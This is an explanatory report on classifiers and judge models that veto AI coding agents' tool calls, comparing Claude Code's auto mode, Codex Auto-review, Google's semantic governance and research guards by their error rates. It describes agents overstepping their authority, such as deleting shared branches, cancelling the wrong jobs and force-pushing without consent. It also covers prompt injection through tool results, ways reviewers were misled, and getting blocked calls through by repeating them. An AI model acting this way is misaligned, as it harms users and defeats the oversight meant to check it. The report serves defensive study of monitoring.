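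| System | Compute (input and output classifiers = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system uses more than 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier. The other gains are less certain. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so the new architecture probably explains little of that drop. The final jailbreak rate is based on one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts. At the rate in the row above, the expected number would be 1.7, so the difference could easily be chance.

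These tests were also about chat, not tool use. Sharma and colleagues list the chatbot setting as a limitation, and the attackers in both rounds tried to extract written answers about weapons. The results don't indicate how often such a classifier would stop a wrong payment or deletion.

Classifiers that scan requests and replies can keep an agent within its job as well as block dangerous content. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Uber that checks whether requests and replies belong to a customer-facing agent's job. A language model drafts the list of allowed requests from the agent's code and product documents, and developers extend it using real traffic. On Uber's own benchmark, the system's miss rate was 4.7%, compared with 25.0% for a generic language-model check. The evaluated checks don't inspect anything the agent does between the request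 and the reply.

### Scanning what the tools return

Prompt injection reaches the agent in material that its tools return, so a scan of the user's prompt cannot find it. Claude Code's auto mode therefore scans file contents, web pages, shell output and the results of external tools before they reach the agent. If a result looks like an attempt to redirect the agent, the scanner adds a warning to the agent's context. The warning tells the agent to treat the material as suspect and to go by what the user actually asked for. The agent still receives the result. (Anthropic calls the scanner a probe but does not say whether it reads activations.)

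False alarms do less harm when the scanner adds a warning instead of blocking the result. An agent researching prompt injection for its user can still read an article full of sample attacks, which a blocking scanner would withhold. But the warning protects the user only if the agent heeds it, and the agent also reads the planted text, which is written to influence it. Auto mode therefore also checks the agent's subsequent actions with a classifier that never receives the tool results. Anthropic gives no error rates for the scan itself, so it is hard to say how much protection the warning adds.

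### One command in two folders

Suppose an agent proposes `rm -rf data/`. In a scratch folder that the agent just created, this removes some temporary files, but the same command in the folder behind a company's live website may destroy the only copy of the customers' uploads. The two cases differ in the working directory, the contents of the folder, whether a backup exists and what the user asked for.

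A content classifier is trained to recognize harmful text, but the delete command looks the same whether it targets production or scratch data. None of Llama Guard's original categories covers deleting the wrong folder. Yang points out that the classifier's verdict on a delete command depends on the surrounding text, not on whether the deletion can be undone. It could pass the production deletion because the conversation is polite, and flag the scratch deletion because a file has a violent name.

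More context helps a classifier only if the classifier uses it. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety From Within*, give an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile an invoice. The agent pays the right vendor the right amount, and no single message looks harmful, but the user authorised only a review.

One study tested three guard models on pairs of agent histories with identical messages and an identical final tool call. The histories differed only in the description of the called tool, which lacked some information in the unsafe version. The guards scored the unsafe version higher no more often than chance. When the pairs differed in openly harmful content instead, the guards ranked more than 70% of them correctly.

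The models' activations did contain the missing distinction. A linear readout from the guards' middle layers ranked up to 94% of the tool-use pairs correctly, but the signal weakened towards the final layer, where a guard produces its written verdict. The readout for unsafe tool use did worse on harmful content, and vice versa, so training a guard on more toxic text is unlikely to teach it much about unsafe tool use such as unauthorised payments.

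### Guard models trained on tool calls

The obvious remedy is to train guards on actions in context. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces TS-Bench, a dataset built from agent logs, with 2,193 steps for training and 7,188 for testing. Each step consists of the user's request, the history so far, the available tools and a proposed call, and is labeled safe, controversial or unsafe. The paper's guard, TS-Guard, judges whether the request is harmful, whether the call is linked to a planted instruction, and whether the call is safe.

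The table gives results for two parts of the test set, with controversial steps counted as unsafe. The AgentHarm part centres on harmful user requests. In the AgentDojo part, the user's request is innocent and the danger comes from planted instructions. The false positive rates are calculated from the accuracy, recall and case counts that Mou and colleagues report.

| Guard | AgentHarm: recall | AgentHarm: false positives | AgentDojo: recall | AgentDojo: false positives |
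|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 81% | 18% | 22% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 85% | 31% | 2% | 1% |
| GPT-4o with a prompt | 96% | 78% | 100% | 62% |
| TS-Guard | 97% | 46% | 89% | 7% |

The content guards detect harmful tool calls fairly well when the request itself is harmful, but miss most of them when it isn't. TS-Guard removes most of that difference. However, it also flags nearly half of the safe steps in the AgentHarm part, perhaps because it classifies a harmless step as unsafe when the request around it looks harmful.

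*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with matched examples. Its software generates an agent history that leads up to a risky decision, then continues it in three ways: the agent takes the unsafe action, declines, or notices the risk and finishes the task safely. A separate example uses the same tools for a harmless task. A guard that has learned only that a tool is dangerous will misclassify some of these examples.

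Zheng and colleagues compare guards by F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines recall with precision (the share of flagged cases that are unsafe). On single steps from TS-Bench, StepGuard averaged 84.1, TS-Guard 79.9, Llama Guard 3 54.2 and Qwen3Guard 38.6. StepGuard's whole lead over the content guards comes from steps with planted instructions, where it scored 93.0 and Llama Guard 3 scored 26.1. On the steps from AgentHarm, Llama Guard 3 scored higher, with 82.3 to StepGuard's 75.2. An operator worried about both planted instructions and harmful requests may want both kinds of guard.

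Guards for agents also differ in which mistakes they make. In the same study, AgentDoG, which was trained on over 100,000 synthetic agent histories, wrongly flagged about 73% of safe actions and missed about 1% of unsafe ones. TS-Guard wrongly flagged about 6% and missed 25%. StepGuard's training gives extra weight to whichever class, safe or unsafe, the model is currently getting wrong more often. Compared with ordinary training, this raised the share of AgentDojo tasks that a guarded agent completed from 85.3% to 90.7%, while successful attacks rose from 0.9% to 1.2%. StepGuard interfered with harmless tasks much more on AgentHarm, where it cut their completion rate from 70.9% to 52.8% while cutting the score for malicious behaviour from 22.8 to 3.4.

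Jiao and Anderson used their finding about activations to build a guard called TACIT, which adds a probe to an ordinary, unmodified 4-billion-parameter model. That model reads a record of the agent's work, so the operator doesn't need access to the agent's own activations. Across six benchmarks, the probe averaged 80.7 on macro-F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes), compared with 62.3 for AgentDoG, the best of the three released guards they tested. But the probe had trained on other cases from the same six benchmarks. When they left each benchmark out of training in turn, a refined version of TACIT led by only 65.7 to 61.1. TACIT takes about 40 milliseconds per verdict, which is fast enough to run before every call. However, the benchmarks mostly score completed histories, while a check before a call has only a partial history to work from.

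An operator who can afford a large model may not need specialised training for accuracy. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, Qwen3.5, a general model with 397 billion parameters, averaged 84.4 on single steps with only a prompt. StepGuard matches that score with about one hundredth of the parameters.

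## Judge models that veto a proposed action

A judge model receives a written policy, a record of the session and the proposed tool call, then gives a verdict. Unlike a rule list, it can compare the call with what the user asked for, though this comparison is the hardest part of the check.

Anthropic describes an incident in which a Claude Code user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a project's code, and teams usually keep shared copies of their branches on a server. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected some by a name pattern and issued a command to delete them. A judge model has to answer four questions about this command:

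1. *What would the call do?* It would remove the branches for the whole team, and some may hold work that exists nowhere else.
2. *Does a block rule apply?* Yes, if the policy forbids irreversible deletion.
3. *Does an exception apply?* The policy might let the agent delete things it created itself during the session, but it did not create these branches.
4. *Did the user authorise it?* The user wanted a clean-up, but may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

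The judge vetoes the call if no exception applies and there is no clear authorisation. Claude Code's auto mode works through the questions in this order. OpenAI and Google sell judges that weigh similar factors, but the three products differ in which calls they judge, what evidence the judge gets and how explicit the user's authorisation has to be.

### Which calls reach the judge in auto mode

In auto mode, the harness allows most actions without consulting the judge. It allows a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading files and searching code. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because the user can review them later through version control. The harness applies the user's permission rules before consulting the judge, according to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, so a deny rule blocks a call even if the judge would have allowed it.

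Auto mode suspends some of the user's allow rules. A user who is tired of permission prompts may have allowed every command that starts with `python`. A Python script can do almost anything, so if that rule stayed active, some of the most dangerous commands would never reach the judge. Narrow rules such as `npm test` stay active. Even these can let through a harmful argument that the user didn't foresee, so Anthropic offers a setting that sends every shell command to the judge, which delays each one.

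The judge reviews all other actions: the remaining shell commands, web requests, external tool calls, subagent launches and changes to files outside the project.

### A fixed prompt with editable parts

Anthropic calls this judge a classifier, but it is a language model with a long prompt (Claude Sonnet 4.6, when Anthropic first described the system). Most of the prompt is a template, the same for every user, that explains how to interpret a call. It tells the judge to consider what a command does, whatever it looks like. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the judge evaluates the script's contents, which it can read because the call that wrote the script is in its record. The judge therefore has more information about the command `python cleanup.py` than a hook that receives only the command. Under the template, anything the agent chose on its own is unauthorised until the user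 says otherwise, and "can we fix this?" is a question, not an instruction.

The template has three slots that users and administrators can edit:

- The *environment* lists the code hosts, storage and internet domains that the organisation trusts. By default, the judge trusts only the project folder and the servers linked to it when the session started.
- The *block rules* describe what the judge should stop. The first version had more than twenty, against destroying or leaking data, weakening security, using things the agent has no reason to trust, and bypassing review or affecting other people's work.
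- The *exceptions* describe harmless actions that a block rule would otherwise catch, such as installing a package that the project already lists as a requirement.

All three are written in ordinary prose. Anthropic has since split the block rules into hard and soft ones. An exception or an explicit request from the user can override a soft rule but not a hard one. The built-in hard rule forbids sending data to outsiders. A developer can add exceptions that override the organisation's soft rules, so an administrator who wants a firm limit has to write a hard rule or, better, an ordinary deny rule, which doesn't depend on a language model.

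Claude Code ignores changes to these lists in a project's own settings files. Otherwise, someone could publish a code repository whose settings exempt it from the rules.

### Fast answers first, reasoning only on flagged calls

The judge runs in up to two stages, starting with the one-word filter described earlier. If the filter doesn't flag a call, the harness runs the call. If the filter flags it, the judge gets the prompt again, this time with a final instruction to reason before deciding. The rest of the prompt is unchanged, so the system can reuse nearly all the computation from the first stage, and most of the added computation is for the reasoning.

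The second stage cuts the false positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. But it reviews only the calls that the fast first stage flagged, so it can't catch a dangerous call that the first stage missed, and its reasoning can lead it to approve a call that was correctly blocked. The full system therefore misses at least as many dangerous calls as the first stage alone.

Qwen Code, another coding agent, uses the same two stages, according to its *Auto Mode* documentation. It also suspends overly broad allow rules while the mode is on.

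Claude Code has changed how it reports a veto. In most sessions, the judge now rates each action on an internal severity scale instead of writing an explanation. The user sees only "Blocked by classifier" and loses a clue about which fact the judge was missing.

### Auto-review judges requests to leave the sandbox

Codex runs its commands in a sandbox, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a judge that reviews only requests to go outside it. Codex can act inside the sandbox without review, but it must request approval for actions such as opening a blocked network connection or editing a file outside the permitted folders. Auto-review has a second Codex agent answer these requests in place of the person who normally would, and it leaves the sandbox's restrictions unchanged.

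*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative sample of 10,000 agent actions at OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

Trębacz and colleagues also write that the agent doesn't approve its own requests because its training rewards finishing the user's task, which pushes it to treat an approval step as an obstacle. The reviewer only decides whether one action should run. It assesses the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact, and it can approve a risky action that the user explicitly requested. At launch, the reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking on a low reasoning setting. In OpenAI's tests,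 stronger models were better at identifying risks and inferring what the user wanted.

If an agent proposes `rm -rf data/` in the project folder, auto mode sends the command to the judge unless a permission rule has already settled it. Its default policy blocks the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. Under Auto-review, a command that can run inside the sandbox needs no approval, so the deletion can go ahead without review if the agent may write to that folder. However, Codex's operating-system limits apply even when no review takes place, while auto mode works without a sandbox unless the user adds one.

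The sandbox's settings determine how much the reviewer has to do. OpenAI advises users with too many review requests to widen the sandbox in small, exact steps. It warns against rules that allow all commands beginning with `python`, which a sizable minority of its own staff had written.

### Google tests a call against two things

Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* describes a judge for business agents, placed at a gateway between the agent and its model. When the model proposes a tool call, the gateway intercepts the response and sends the judge the call, the user's prompt, the chat history, the list of tools and the company's rules. The judge checks whether the call complies with the rules and whether it matches what the user asked for. If either check fails, the gateway replaces the call with a denial message, so the harness never receives a call to run.

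Google's example is a finance team's agent that can search a shared drive, read files, send email and delete drafts. The company's only rule is that unreleased quarterly results may go only to `example.com` addresses until the earnings release, however urgent the request or senior the person asking. Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* reports how the judge handles three cases.

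| Proposed call | Company rule | User's request | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email the results to the company's controller | Passes | Passes | Allow |
| Email them to an outside investor, with a copy to a personal Gmail address | Fails | Passes, if the user asked for it | Deny |
| Delete the drafts in a Forecasts folder, after hidden text in a document told the agent to | No rule on deletion | Fails | Deny |

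The user can't authorise the second call, because the company made its rule for this situation. The rule doesn't cover deleting drafts, so in the third case the only sign of an attack is that the user didn't ask for the deletion. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* explains that operators can switch off the check against the user's request. This company's policy wouldn't stop the deletion if that check were off. Without the company rule, the agent would send the investor the results whenever an employee asked it to.

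The judge applies the rules as written in prose, so they are easy to change without translating them into code. A cap on a refund's `amount`, one of Google's examples, still belongs in a rule in code, but prose is more useful for a condition such as "unreleased quarterly results", because no field in an email records whether it contains them.

The judge also needs the facts that a rule depends on. It can't apply "before the earnings release" without the date, so Deepti Sehrawat, an engineer at Google, advises developers to put the date in the agent's instructions. She also warns that verdicts may vary because they come from a language model, and recommends a trial period in which the system logs its verdicts without enforcing them. In one sample log entry, a verdict on a refund used 1,859 tokens, mostly to read the case, and the judge's answer took only 43.

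### What the judge should be shown

Anthropic gives its judge model only the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's instruction file. It removes the agent's messages to the user and everything the tools returned.

The agent's prose could mislead the judge. An agent trying to finish its task may write that the user implicitly approved a deletion earlier, and a judge that reads this may accept the claim. Instructions planted in tool results could also mislead it. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to a web address, and the agent tries to. The judge never receives the file and doesn't need it to veto the call, because the user didn't ask the agent to send the passwords anywhere.

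In Anthropic's tests, the judge did worse on overeager actions when it also received the agent's prose and the tool results. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent less room to present its actions favourably. When the judge received only the tool calls, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

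Hiding tool results from the judge also removes legitimate evidence. An agent may run a command that prints the name of a temporary folder, store the name in a variable and then propose `rm -rf "$VAR"`. If the value came only from the command's output, the judge can't determine which folder the agent would delete. Auto mode has blocked such commands by default since version 2.1.205, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The agent can get past the block by writing the full path into the command, which lets the judge evaluate the path. But the first attempt fails even when deleting the folder would be harmless.

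OpenAI gives its reviewer more information, namely the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and the relevant tool calls with their outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also run its own read-only checks, though it rarely does. It could, for example, look up what `$VAR` contains before deciding. But this access means that the agent's account of events and any planted text can also reach the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands without the user's approval, though they don't say whether tool outputs were the cause.

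Published results make it hard to tell which choice is better. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, prompt injection succeeded in 5.83% of attempts against Codex with Auto-review and in none against Claude Code with auto mode. But the two agents also used different models, and the attacks almost never succeeded against Claude's models even without a judge. A fair test would keep the agent and the judge model fixed and change only the record.

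Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a partial compromise. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, such as `git reset --hard`, the judge now also gets the repository's current status, which lists changed files. Before the agent uploads code, the system checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. The judge thus gets a few facts that matter for the decision without the rest of the tool output. This resembles LeanGuard's snapshots of a database, and it seems a better approach than either extreme, as long as someone has anticipated which facts a decision will need. (An attacker might still hide a message in a file name, but has much less room there than on a web page.)

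### "Clean up old branches" and "cancel my job"

In a second incident from Anthropic's log, a user of a shared computing cluster told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent queried the cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode is designed to block this, because the job might have been the wrong one or someone else's.

Suppose the job's identifier was `abc123`. The judge receives the user's three words, the agent's query and a command to delete `abc123`, but not the answer to the query. It therefore can't determine whether the cluster listed exactly one job under the user's name, the cluster listed five similar names, or the agent made the identifier up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for resistance to planted text, but exempts jobs that the agent itself started earlier in the session.

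Auto-review would have more information to base its decision on. Connecting to the cluster normally means leaving the sandbox, so the request would reach the reviewer, which could read the list of jobs or look up the owner. It could reasonably approve the deletion if only one job belonged to the user, but would have good reason to refuse if several did.

The extra evidence helps much less with the branches. A list with dates and authors shows which branches are old, but the request is unclear about whether the user meant the ones on the server, and only the user can clarify that.

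Auto mode handles ambiguous requests by requiring the user's message to describe the agent's next action directly and specifically. "Force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites the branch's shared history, but "clean up the repo" doesn't. To authorise deleting a branch on the server, the user must name both the deletion and its target. Google's test is looser, because a call need only be consistent with the request. Deleting old branches from a server is arguably consistent with "clean up old branches", so Google would probably need a separate rule to stop it.

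The judge doesn't always apply its high standard. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that auto mode had let through, the judge had usually identified the danger but then treated something the user had said as consent. In one example, the user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed changes to shared code), and the judge treated this as permission for a force-push. Anthropic tried to correct the error by changing the prompt, but no change it tried did more good than harm. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* lists unclear intent among the conditions in which risky actions may get through.

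Users can also withdraw permission in conversation. If someone writes "don't push until I review", the judge blocks uploads that it would otherwise allow, and the agent can't lift the ban by deciding that the review has happened. But the ban exists only as a message, so unlike a deny rule, it may be lost when the harness shortens the history of a long session.

Delegation can make a request look more authorised than it is. When an agent launches a subagent, the agent's instructions take the place of the user's message in the subagent's record. If the main agent decided by itself to delete some branches and delegated the work, the judge would find a clear order to delete them in that record. Auto mode therefore judges the delegation before the subagent starts, while the judge can still compare it with what the user wrote. The judge also reviews the subagent's full history at the end, in case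 planted text has redirected the subagent, but a bad verdict then only adds a warning to the results.

Codex has a more reliable way to record consent. After a denial, the user can select the denied action from a list and approve it for one retry. The harness then adds a marker of this approval to the reviewer's record. The marker comes from outside the agent and covers a single action, like the manager's approval record in the refund example. The reviewer still judges the retry and can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

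### A probability threshold on fixed answers

The judges so far return their verdicts as text, and a large model has to read a long record each time. *Think Before You Act* (2026), published in October, tests a smaller judge that can only choose between fixed answers. The system, JevAct, works in four steps:

1. Before the agent goes into service, Claude Opus 4.6 turns the company's policy into yes-or-no questions for each tool that changes records. It also writes a logical rule for combining the answers, and code that computes facts such as dates and amounts.
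2. When the agent proposes such a call, the code looks for violations in the tool records.
3. A model called Kev-27B answers the questions that depend on the conversation. It generates no text, and returns a probability for each answer in a single pass.
4. The harness flags the call if the code finds a violation or the answers fail the rule. The agent then gets the reasons and a chance to revise.

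An answer counts as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 0.05 or less. For an airline's cancellation tool, one question is whether the user asked to cancel or only inquired about cancelling. If Kev assigns "yes" a probability of 0.03, the answer is "no" and the harness flags the call. At 0.20, the gate counts the answer as "yes", even though "no" is four times as likely.

This favours the agent, whereas auto mode's first stage favours blocking. The reason is the number of questions, since the airline policy produced 86 for six tools, or about 14 for each. If one reported violation were enough to flag a call, and each question had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the gate would flag about half of all acceptable calls. The researchers also dropped 17 of the 86 questions because Kev confidently reported violations too often on test calls.

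They ran each task three times with the gate and three times without, and counted the tasks that an agent solved every time:

| Benchmark | Agents tested | Agents that improved | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, telecom | 8 | 8 | +6.1 to +41.2 |
| τ²-bench, airline | 6 | 4 | −4 to +10 |
| BFCL (function calls, no written policy) | 9 | 9 | +0.1 to +9.6 |

The telecom results mostly concern a different failure, in which agents tend to give up on a customer too early. A separate check makes them try the remaining troubleshooting steps first. The gain also depended on which model simulated the customer. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 with another model, success changed by −1.8 points (95% confidence interval −7.9 to +4.4).

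The airline tasks say more about vetoes on tool calls. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, the researchers ran the 50 tasks once with different parts of the gate:

| Version of the gate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No gate | 50.0% |
| Every call that changes records flagged once, without judging it | 50.0% |
| Kev's questions only | 57.1% |
| Code only | 68.0% |
| Code and Kev's questions | 72.0% |

Most of the improvement came from the code. With the judge added, the agent solved two more tasks out of 50, which could easily be chance. For another agent, gpt-oss-120b, flagging calls at random helped as much as the full gate, so that agent seems to have benefited from a second attempt rather than from the judge's verdicts.

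However, the small judge, Kev-27B, cost an estimated $0.0017 per task with GPT-4.1 as the agent, compared with $0.0231 for GPT-4.1 as the judge. The agent did about as well with either judge.

JevAct is also a weaker barrier than the vendors' judges. An agent gets two revisions of a call that changes records. If it proposes the call again after that, the harness runs it without another check. This keeps a mistaken judge from blocking the work forever, but it also lets an agent get a rejected call through by continuing to propose it.

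The compiled questions also miss some incorrect calls. Of 101 incorrect calls the researchers examined, 42 violated none of the questions. The questions encode the airline's policy, and a call can follow that policy without being what the customer asked for.

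## How often judge models are right, and how they compare with human approval

Anthropic and OpenAI have published error rates for their judge models, and outside researchers have also tested auto mode. Auto mode's reported miss rate ranges from about 6% to 81%, mostly because the testers chose very different cases.

### Anthropic's three sets of test cases

Anthropic's test in March 2026 used 10,000 real tool calls from its staff, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 synthetic data leaks. An overeager action is meant to help the user but goes beyond what the user authorised. The 52 came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards.

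| Stage | Acceptable calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage reverses about 810 of the filter's 850 blocks on ordinary calls, but it also multiplies the miss rate by about 2.6 for overeager actions and about 3.2 for leaks.

Most of the misses that Anthropic examined were errors about whether the user had consented, like the force-push after "clean up the PR". In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the judge treated that approval as covering the new action. The command itself shows that a force-push is dangerous, but whether the user agreed to it depends on how broadly a vague instruction is interpreted, and a long session often contains one that could almost be read as permission.

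The change between the two stages fits this explanation. To lift a mistaken block, the second stage has to find that the user asked for the risky-looking command. In looking for that request, it can also mistake similar wording for permission. The full system missed roughly nine overeager actions. The first-stage filter had flagged five or six of them, but the second stage then allowed them.

The judge missed nine of only 52 overeager actions, so the 95% confidence interval for its true miss rate is wide, from about 9% to 30%. The set also contains only actions that somebody noticed, and the miss rate on the others could be higher or lower. The filter's 6.6% isn't a whole number of cases out of 52, so it is probably an average over repeated runs.

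### What a block means when danger is rare

A false positive rate of 0.4% sounds negligible. How many of the blocks are correct, though, also depends on how common dangerous calls are:

share of blocks that are correct = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f)

Here p is the share of calls that are dangerous, r is the recall and f is the false positive rate. With Anthropic's figures, r is 0.83 and f is 0.004. The table applies them to 100,000 calls.

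| Dangerous calls | Dangerous calls blocked | Dangerous calls missed | Acceptable calls blocked | Blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 830 | 170 | 396 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 17 | 400 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 2 | 400 | 2% |

If one call in 1,000 is dangerous, about five in six blocks stop acceptable calls. Correct blocks outnumber mistaken ones only if more than about one call in 200 is dangerous. Neither company has published an estimate of the share of calls that are dangerous.

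The judge can still be useful. In the middle row, it stops 83 dangerous calls and needlessly blocks 400 acceptable ones, and after a needless block the agent usually needs just one more attempt. But a count of blocks is poor evidence that a judge is preventing harm. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, include at least one denial, and calls this evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". At a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 acceptable calls has a 10% chance of at least one denial (if the errors are independent), even if the agent never proposes anything dangerous.

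The 0.4% may be slightly too high because it counts every block on the employees' traffic as a mistake. If ten of those 10,000 calls were dangerous, about eight of the 40 blocks were correct.

### Why OpenAI's approval rate shows nothing about safety

In OpenAI's illustrative sample from April 2026, Auto-review denied seven of the 720 actions it judged. Trębacz and colleagues also report that it approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox that users had already approved.

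Suppose ten of the 720 requests were dangerous. A perfect reviewer would deny those ten and approve the other 98.6%. A reviewer that denied seven requests at random would approve 99.0% and probably catch none of the dangerous ones. The two approval rates are close because nearly all the requests are safe.

Trębacz and colleagues rightly list the approval rate under usability, because it shows how rarely the judge gets in the way. It isn't exactly one minus the false positive rate, because it is measured against what users approved, and some of the 0.9% of requests that the judge denied may have been dangerous commands that a tired user let through.

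For safety, OpenAI used mostly synthetic cases:

| Test | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Overeager actions: unintended data transfer, weakened security, irreversible operations | 90.3% |
| Prompt injection: remote code, stolen secrets, uploads to outsiders | 99.3% |
| Prompt injection, with deletion and data tampering included | 90.2% |
| MonitoringBench, hard version | 96.1% |

On MonitoringBench, the judge gets credit for a whole sequence of actions if it rejects any one of them, which is easier than catching each bad action. The drop from 99.3% to 90.2% is partly due to disagreement over labels. According to Trębacz and colleagues, the judge allowed the additional cases mostly because it considered them not serious enough to reject, and the researchers often agreed.

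OpenAI's judge scored 90.3% on overeager actions and Anthropic's scored 83%, but the difference may come from the test cases rather than the judges. OpenAI used synthetic cases, which may be more clear-cut than the cases Anthropic collected from actions its agent had attempted. OpenAI also doesn't report the number of cases, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval for its figure.

### Outside tests of auto mode

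Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a fair complaint in *Overeager Coding Agents* that the vendors' own tests behind such figures cover one agent on a closed set of cases. Their benchmark has 500 harmless tasks. In one example, three of four coding agents from different makers destroyed a file named `.env.old` while tidying up. The benchmark measures how often agents overstep, but not how often a judge stops them.

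Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the judge in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests to delete branches, cancel cluster jobs, restart services or delete stored files. The requests vary in how specific they are, how many targets they cover and how risky the environment is. A fixed list defines what each request authorises. For example, "Cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" covers `job-dev-4812-a` but not the similarly named `job-dev-4812-s`.

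The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond the request.

| Actions | Unauthorised actions missed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 81.0% (115 of 142) | 19.8% (22 of 111) |
| The 160 that reached the judge | 70.3% (64 of 91) | 31.9% (22 of 69) |

The other 93 actions were edits to project files, which auto mode doesn't send to the judge. The second row is therefore the fairer measure of the judge, and the result is still very poor. Auto mode let through 17 of 22 unauthorised branch actions and 17 of 32 unauthorised job actions, although Anthropic gives a branch deletion and a job cancellation as examples of what auto mode is designed to block.

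The miss rate was higher for requests that named a single target (94.4%) than for requests with a wide selection of targets (77.6%), though the mix of tasks explains part of the gap. Ji and colleagues suspect that the judge reacts to how broad a command looks without establishing whether each target belongs to the user. It often couldn't establish this from the records it gets, which don't include the list of jobs and their owners.

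In the riskier environments, the judge became stricter but not much more accurate. Its miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, while the share of authorised actions it blocked rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

Ji and colleagues stress that their 81% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. They put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and more than half of the actions in their test were unauthorised, which is surely far more than in ordinary work. They also used simulated command-line tools, and a language model labelled the actions (a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44). The results show how badly the judge can do when whether an action is allowed depends on the exact scope of a request, but not how often such cases arise. With auto mode on, the agent finished 42 of the 128 tasks without touching anything off limits, compared with 38 when it was off. With only one run per task, that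 difference could easily be chance.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used two benchmarks and counted harmed tasks instead of individual actions. SABER has 682 shell tasks in which a reasonable request can lead to a leak, a deletion or a weakened security control. In the 102 dangerous tasks of YoloFS-Ext, the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly destroys a file. Each has a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so any block on a twin is a mistake.

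| Outcome | No approval | Auto mode | Caper in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SABER: tasks that ended in harm | 19.7% | 14.8% | 10.0% |
| SABER: tasks completed safely | 57.4% | 44.0% | 45.5% |
| YoloFS-Ext: dangerous tasks that ended in harm | 71.6% | 62.7% | 6.9% |
| YoloFS-Ext: harmless twins blocked | – | 3.9% | 2.0% |

On SABER, runs with auto mode had about a quarter less harm and noticeably fewer completed tasks. On YoloFS-Ext, the improvement is nine tasks out of 102, which may be chance. The first two columns differ in harness as well as approval step, because the agent ran in Claude Code with auto mode and in a simpler harness without it. The judge was `gpt-5.6-luna`, an OpenAI model, and the agent was GLM-5.3-Flash. The test therefore covers auto mode's rules and two-stage design, but not the judge model that Anthropic's customers get.

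The researchers built both Caper and YoloFS-Ext, so a good result for Caper there is to be expected, but its mechanism is still instructive. Caper first runs the command in a copy of the workspace with no network access, records which files change and which connections the command attempts, and gives that report to the judge. If the judge blocks the command, Caper restores the earlier state. The report can show effects that the command's text doesn't reveal. For example, `make clean && make` may delete only old build files in one project but the whole source folder in another.

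An experiment with a single judge model separates the effect of this information from the effect of strictness. When the judge read the full conversation but no report, 17.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm and the judge blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. With the report, harm fell to 7.8% and mistaken blocks to 1.0%. Telling a judge to be more careful would be unlikely to achieve both reductions, because it would still have no way to distinguish the dangerous tasks from their harmless twins.

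Wu, Chen and colleagues left out Codex's Auto-review because most of the harms in their benchmarks happen inside the sandbox and would never reach it. The available error rates for Auto-review therefore come mainly from OpenAI. The main exception is a prompt-injection test by Trajectory Labs, paid for by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic.

### What 1,053 testers let through

A judge that misses 17% of overeager actions may still be better than the person it replaces. Anthropic's strongest evidence is an experiment it published in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 people for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded the person's answer. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

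The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

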